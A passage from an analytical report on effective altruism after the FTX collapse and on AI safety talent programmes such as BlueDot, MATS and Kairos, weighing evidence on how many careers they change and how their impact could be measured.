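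The Future Fund's staff resigned, and grantees still waiting for money did not get it. FTX's bankruptcy estate could also try to recover money already paid. Effective Ventures, the charity that houses CEA, agreed to pay the estate about $27 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

Movement building may have helped to cause the harm, since it gave Bankman-Fried a moral reason to get rich and then gave him prestige. hbesceli writes that many EA leaders supported and celebrated him, so the collapse happened within EA as well as to it. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) blames the movement for relying on well-meaning individuals when institutions should have limited the risks they took. However, many other people took the same career advice without defrauding anyone, and he might have gone into finance anyway. It is easier to fault the movement for failing to scrutinise him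 once he was rich. Even a commenter on Rosenfeld's post who had called for whistleblowing and outside reviews was mainly concerned with the people and organisations that received money, rather than donors.

If recruiters take credit for their recruits' donations, they also have to count the harm their recruits cause. Bergal accepts this in an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Her "personal best guess" is that the work of groups focused on catastrophic risks has been very positive on net, even counting Bankman-Fried's actions. She has heard arguments to the contrary but says she won't address most of them there, and she doesn't estimate the harm. Her conclusion depends largely on how much these groups have reduced the risk of catastrophes, which nobody can observe directly. Readers who doubt that the reduction was large have little reason to agree with her.

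There is better evidence that recruiting became harder afterwards. In the Netherlands, the number of people completing EA introductory fellowships fell 27%, from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023 (Leong 2024). Most of the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) programmes shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes a job candidate who had been reluctant to have EA on her CV. CEA's communications team planned to grow from one person to seven in 2025 but reached only three, partly because some candidates were nervous about EA's reputation.

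FTX was not the only cause. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) surveyed EAs and found, in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, that the main sources of dissatisfaction included not only failures of leadership but also disagreement about causes, a lack of diversity and too much attention to AI. ChatGPT also came out in the month FTX collapsed, which may have drawn some students straight to AI safety. The comparison with 2022 is misleading, because FTX's money and Bankman-Fried's fame had brought people in. Robinson and Howie (2025), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, point out in *Stewardship* that CEA's unfinished data suggest EA was still larger in 2025 than in 2021.

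The wider public seems to have been fairly forgiving. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025, which CEA cites, found that people who had heard of EA mostly viewed it favourably, and about as favourably as a year earlier. This suggests that EA's reputation had stopped falling, but doesn't show how far it had fallen since 2022.

### CEA cuts back, then grows

CEA spent 2024 putting its own house in order. It cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, and deliberately put off trying to grow the community. CEA's board had been open to other strategies when it was looking for a new chief executive, but Robinson decided to keep the organisation whole, keep its name and not turn it into an AI organisation. In March 2025 Robinson and Howie announced the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX, with a target of 7.5–10% for that year. The results were well above it:

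| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's spending, like for like | about $20.4 million | $20.5 million |
| CEA's staff at the end of the year | 42 | 66 |
| People attending EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| People attending EAGx, its regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 |
| Students finishing fellowships at supported groups | about 760 | about 935 |

Thirteen of the new staff transferred from sister organisations. Most of the growth in fellowships came from a few pilot universities that get extra attention from CEA, where the number of people finishing one rose from 113 to 235. At the other groups CEA supports, the number rose only from about 650 to 700. So CEA has shown that it can revive a group with enough help, as it did at Stanford, but there is less evidence of a general recovery across campuses.

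The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) aimed for slower growth of 10–15% in 2026 so that it could prepare for faster growth from 2027. In 2026 it also stopped holding check-ins with the groups that receive its Community Building Grants and left them to run their own coordination calls, according to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*.

Robinson and Howie value growth partly as a sign to donors and potential members that EA has recovered. hbesceli replies that a healthy EA would prove its worth by having true and useful things to say. hbesceli mainly worries that EA has become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth, and also says that long-standing members are drifting away and calling themselves "EA-adjacent". But CEA says that morale is much better than in 2023 and 2024. Both could be true if the people hbesceli knows have left and the people CEA meets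 are newer. CEA may also be changing its emphasis. The departing staff member who wrote *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) expects CEA's strategy from 2027 to give some attention to working out how to do the most good, as well as to getting people to do it.

### Student organising moves to AI safety

The idea of separate groups for separate causes is older than the FTX collapse. James and the Cambridge organiser both favoured such groups in their replies to Hawking, because students could join one without making EA part of their identity.

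Open Philanthropy later handed its funding for EA student groups to CEA, then closed its university programme and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the replacement, which combines funding for organisers with mentoring. Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Kairos, which had three staff in January 2026, has raised $50 million and taken over the Global Challenges Project. Chin and Rodskog (2026) say in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that dozens of top universities could sustain an AI safety group but have none.

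One of the main criticisms of EA groups is that students join to explore an open question and find that the organisers have already answered it. An AI safety group avoids this criticism because students can see from its name which problem it considers important. But organisers can still be less than frank. In *AI safety university organizing*, which collects the views of 13 groups, one organiser recalls playing down catastrophic risks at first and letting participants discover them gradually through the reading.

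Groups can also still favour the students who agree fastest. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles that year, which they call an outlier. They advise other groups to identify promising people during the fellowship and invest heavily in them. Hawking thought a focus on a few committed people made sense in AI safety, where one person doing the work is worth more than a hundred sympathetic researchers who stay in other fields. But he also believed that the best safety researchers reason unusually carefully. If he is right, a group that mistakes quick agreement for promise will tend to overlook the students most likely to become good safety researchers.

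## Whether AI safety talent programmes change careers

Students who get interested in AI safety through a university group can rarely go straight into a job in the field. Most first take some of the courses and fellowships known in the field as the talent pipeline. The programmes publish figures showing that many of their alumni now work in AI safety, but it is much harder to find out how many would have done so anyway.

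### From an online course to a job

Many people start with BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as a set of reading groups in Cambridge. According to its *About us* page, it has trained more than 10,000 people, has 20 staff and has raised $71 million. Its free online courses each take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field.

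Those who want to do research then look for a mentor. Kairos runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with researchers remotely. A recent SPAR round received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people.

MATS comes later in the pipeline. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, on a project supervised by someone from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. For the round starting in January 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing. According to MATS, about three-quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months with funding. The programme took 446 fellows in its first four years and moved to three rounds a year in 2026.

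Most MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety. In 2024, 78% of respondents to a MATS survey were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. More than a third of these were independent researchers without an employer. Only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible, and alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. But MATS was also tracing alumni through public information, and its later figures are similar, at about 80% in early 2026 and 75% in late 2026. The survey was therefore probably roughly right about where alumni went, though it doesn't show whether they went there because of MATS.

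### What people say influenced them

The largest body of evidence on that question comes from the funder. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked each of them to name the four most important influences on their career, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. These were some of the answers:

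| Influence | Share who named it | People |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global or EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| The online course that grew into BlueDot's | 2% | 5 |

Sixty per cent is a lot for an open question, since respondents could name anything, and some named a partner or their own curiosity. But Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the programmes themselves, and that people may have thought of the team's grantees because they knew who was asking. The answers also mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and BlueDot were new or did not yet exist, so they are better evidence for spending on university groups and career advice than on today's fellowships.

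Even a more careful sample of the same kind of people would include only those already in the field or close to it. The survey doesn't show two things a funder needs to know to judge university groups: how many students passed through them and went on to do something else, and how many of the 82 would have found AI safety by another route.

An influence can also rank in someone's top four without having changed the outcome. Bergal collected accounts from people whose work she admires, and says she partly cherry-picked them. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance, and a call with 80,000 Hours encouraged him to explore AI safety first. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving guesses that she took AI safety seriously about six months sooner because she met people at Oxford who already thought about it. Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance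 regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. All three could honestly list a programme among their main influences, but only Nanda's account suggests that his career might not have happened without one.

### How many careers BlueDot adds

80,000 Hours has tried to estimate from alumni numbers how many AI safety careers BlueDot has added. By its figures, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people by early 2026, and nearly 1,000 of them had full-time AI safety roles. If each of those 1,000 had only a 10% chance of being there because of the course, BlueDot has added about 100 careers, or 14 for each of the seven people it employed at the time.

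The 10% is an assumption, though BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course suggests it is not absurd. BlueDot accepted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of them did. Twenty of the newcomers, or 16% of the 123, had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believed that most of the twenty would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course. However, ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and may have drawn some of them in by itself. On the other hand, some of the other 85 newcomers, who arrived with tentative plans to work on AI safety, might have dropped those plans without the course.

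A second assumption is easier to miss. If a BlueDot graduate gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the graduate's career has changed but the field hasn't gained a worker, unless the other candidate finds a different job in it. The total is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Chance that the course made the difference | Careers added if nobody equally good would have filled the roles | Careers added if half would have gone to someone equally good |
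|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 |

Changing one hundred careers would be an extraordinary achievement for BlueDot's seven staff, but if they changed only ten, or about one and a half each, it would not be obvious that they did more good there than they could have done in research or policy. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its calculation leaves out the volunteers and others who lead the discussions, alumni who will later quit, and alumni who have yet to find a role.

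The starting figure of 1,000 alumni in AI safety roles should also be treated with caution, because 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Either BlueDot Impact has taught most of the field, or the two counts define an AI safety role differently. BlueDot says that a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Even on that count, its alumni could be a third of them, and if so much of the field has taken the course, many of those people must have decided to join before they took it.

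BlueDot also advertises on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". That is well above the one in seven implied by 80,000 Hours' figures, but BlueDot doesn't explain there which roles it counts as impactful.

### What the programmes publish

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published results of 17 talent programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and Kairos. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking participants.

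Participants themselves don't know whether a programme changed their careers. In MATS's survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who thinks their paper would very likely have appeared anyway can truthfully choose "possibly", so the combined figure is consistent with a large or small effect.

Thomas-Walters was more struck by the 30% of MATS alumni who would have come without a stipend. She suspected that people this committed would have entered the field anyway, and that MATS might be measuring how well it selects people rather than the effect of its teaching. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% is weak evidence for it, because people might also come unpaid if they expect to learn a great deal from a mentor they could not otherwise get.

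Kairos has tried harder than most to narrow the uncertainty. It had an AI agent search for past participants, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time roles at organisations that met its standards. Kairos credits its programmes with a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had no contact with any other AI safety programme. This avoids several programmes claiming the same person, but someone who met only Kairos might still have joined the field through someone else if Kairos had not existed.

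Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. He also pointed out that AI Safety Camp, the only programme in the audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, had done so after struggling to raise money. Better-funded programmes had less reason to do the same. Both points are probably true, and the second is a reason for funders to ask for such assessments. A private investigation may reassure Coefficient Giving, but it doesn't help other donors, or applicants deciding where to spend three months.

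### Comparing people near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed a test that programmes could run on records they already have. Most programmes score their applicants and reject the large majority. Scores are imprecise, so someone just above the cutoff is probably about as able and motivated as someone just below it. The main difference is that only one of them took part, so if their careers then diverge, the programme is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

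Suppose 60% of narrowly accepted applicants are working in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 45% of narrowly rejected applicants. The programme's effect on these applicants would be the difference, 15 percentage points, although the programme would normally advertise the 60%. Researchers could find most people's jobs on LinkedIn instead of relying on surveys, but a programme would need consent or another legal basis for using old applications this way.

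MATS's selection process doesn't fit the design neatly because it has no single cutoff score. After central tests, mentors rank the applicants they want, applicants rank the mentors, and MATS matches the two. MATS also says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before, so some near misses will become fellows the next year, and others will get into a different fellowship. Both would shrink the measured difference. The comparison would therefore show what one programme adds while the others exist, which is useful to its funder, but not what would happen if all the programmes disappeared.

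Small numbers are another problem. A study needs nearly 400 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if a programme raises the share who join the field from 50% to 60%. One fellowship might have thirty places, so several programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters agreed. Even then, a study that found no clear effect might have been too small to detect one.

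Kidd's main objection was that MATS tries to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered it anyway. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Those months matter if AI is advancing quickly. Thomas-Walters answered that comparing accepted and rejected applicants can also measure speed, because the time each person takes to reach a first job is on record.

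A comparison group is especially important for claims about speed because everyone seems to be moving faster. Kairos once thought that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency, with people leaving university or well-paid jobs to start at once. Rejected applicants presumably feel that urgency too, so a programme that compared this year's fellows only with earlier ones would credit itself with a speed-up that the urgency caused.

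Another objection came from a commenter who had worked with the training programme ML4Good. The commenter said that it ran mainly for the best three participants in a group of fifteen, who might achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that its organisers would learn nothing about those three from a study of the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff.

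Marius Hobbhahn's career suggests that both could be right. He was already doing AI safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in 2023, so counting people who enter the field would show no effect on him. But he says that Apollo Research, which he later founded, would not exist without MATS, where he developed its agenda and met its first members. A study that only checked whether people had jobs would miss this kind of result. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations. Counting new organisations as well as jobs would help, but new organisations are rare enough to make the problem of small samples worse.

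Kidd also opposed another commenter's suggestion to choose fellows by lottery from the best applicants. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and would not accept people they hadn't picked. That is a fair objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to looking back at people MATS has already accepted or rejected, which would take none of the mentors' time.

ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It plans to try a comparison group with its next cohort.

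### Too few people, or too few managers

If employers have plenty of good candidates, a programme can change its graduates' careers without changing how much work gets done. The best evidence on this comes from MATS, a training programme with little obvious reason to play down the demand for its graduates. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that organisations often had more talented juniors than they could take on. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people properly, so organisations hired those who needed the least supervision. AI tools were raising the bar further, because beginners often miss bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice.

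Supply has meanwhile grown very fast. Programmes are training an estimated 2,000 or so research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows of other kinds. That is more researchers than 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025, although some people do more than one fellowship. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She is wary of assuming that they all place as many people as MATS does, since MATS's prestige helps its fellows and shorter or remote programmes may do worse.

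Management and operations jobs are harder to fill. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in which AI safety organisations said they struggled most to find people such as chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and senior programme managers. Kairos and Constellation report that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified people, while one for other work may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. Christopher Clay argued in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) that the programmes contribute to this imbalance because they select for research ability, which fills the field with people who have it.

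Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. 80,000 Hours says employers often reject experienced managers who know too little about AI safety. But several people quoted in *AI safety is maturing* thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about it for most such roles in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. A commenter who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear of a shortage, having met many accomplished people trying to enter the field. If the commenter and the people quoted are right, employers could hire some of these candidates now and teach them about AI safety on the job.

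MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, arguing that promising ideas now outnumber the people able to manage them. Kairos and Constellation have started a three-month residency for generalists. These programmes could also make the research fellowships more useful, since new organisations and competent research managers make room for more junior researchers.

Another junior researcher can still be valuable. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second-best, in which case finding the best one matters even when hundreds apply. Fellowships also help employers choose. The managers MATS interviewed put more trust in a recommendation from a researcher they knew than in credentials or publications, and a fellowship gives such a researcher three months to watch someone work. So a programme might save employers a lot of time even if it added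 nobody to the field.

Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, just after they appoint someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if their choice had not applied. Until somebody does this, the assumption that half of BlueDot's alumni displaced someone equally good remains a guess. Half may be too low for junior research posts and is probably too high for operations.

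### Whether the work helps

An exact count of added careers would not measure whether those careers make AI safer. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought most current alignment work was useless, like most work in any field. Another commenter, replying to Kairos, worried such work could do harm. If an AI company needs some safety researchers to release its products, and those researchers are harder to find than other staff, training more of them lets the company move faster.

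A student organiser answered that safety is so much smaller than the rest of AI research that training one safety researcher would be worth it even if it also meant accidentally training one ordinary AI researcher. MATS seems to do far better than that, since only one of the 72 alumni in its survey was working on making AI more capable. But this doesn't address the objection, which is about people who do exactly the safety work they trained for. It is strongest if companies hold back products for lack of safety staff, and neither side offered evidence on whether they do.

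80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential or by associating AI safety with liberal politics. It says that anyone who believes this has a valid reason to avoid field-building, but could instead support only the kinds of work they think are beneficial. Donors can follow this sensible advice only if they know what a programme's alumni work on. The usual headline figure, the share of alumni working in AI safety, doesn't separate work a donor would gladly fund from work the donor thinks is dangerous.
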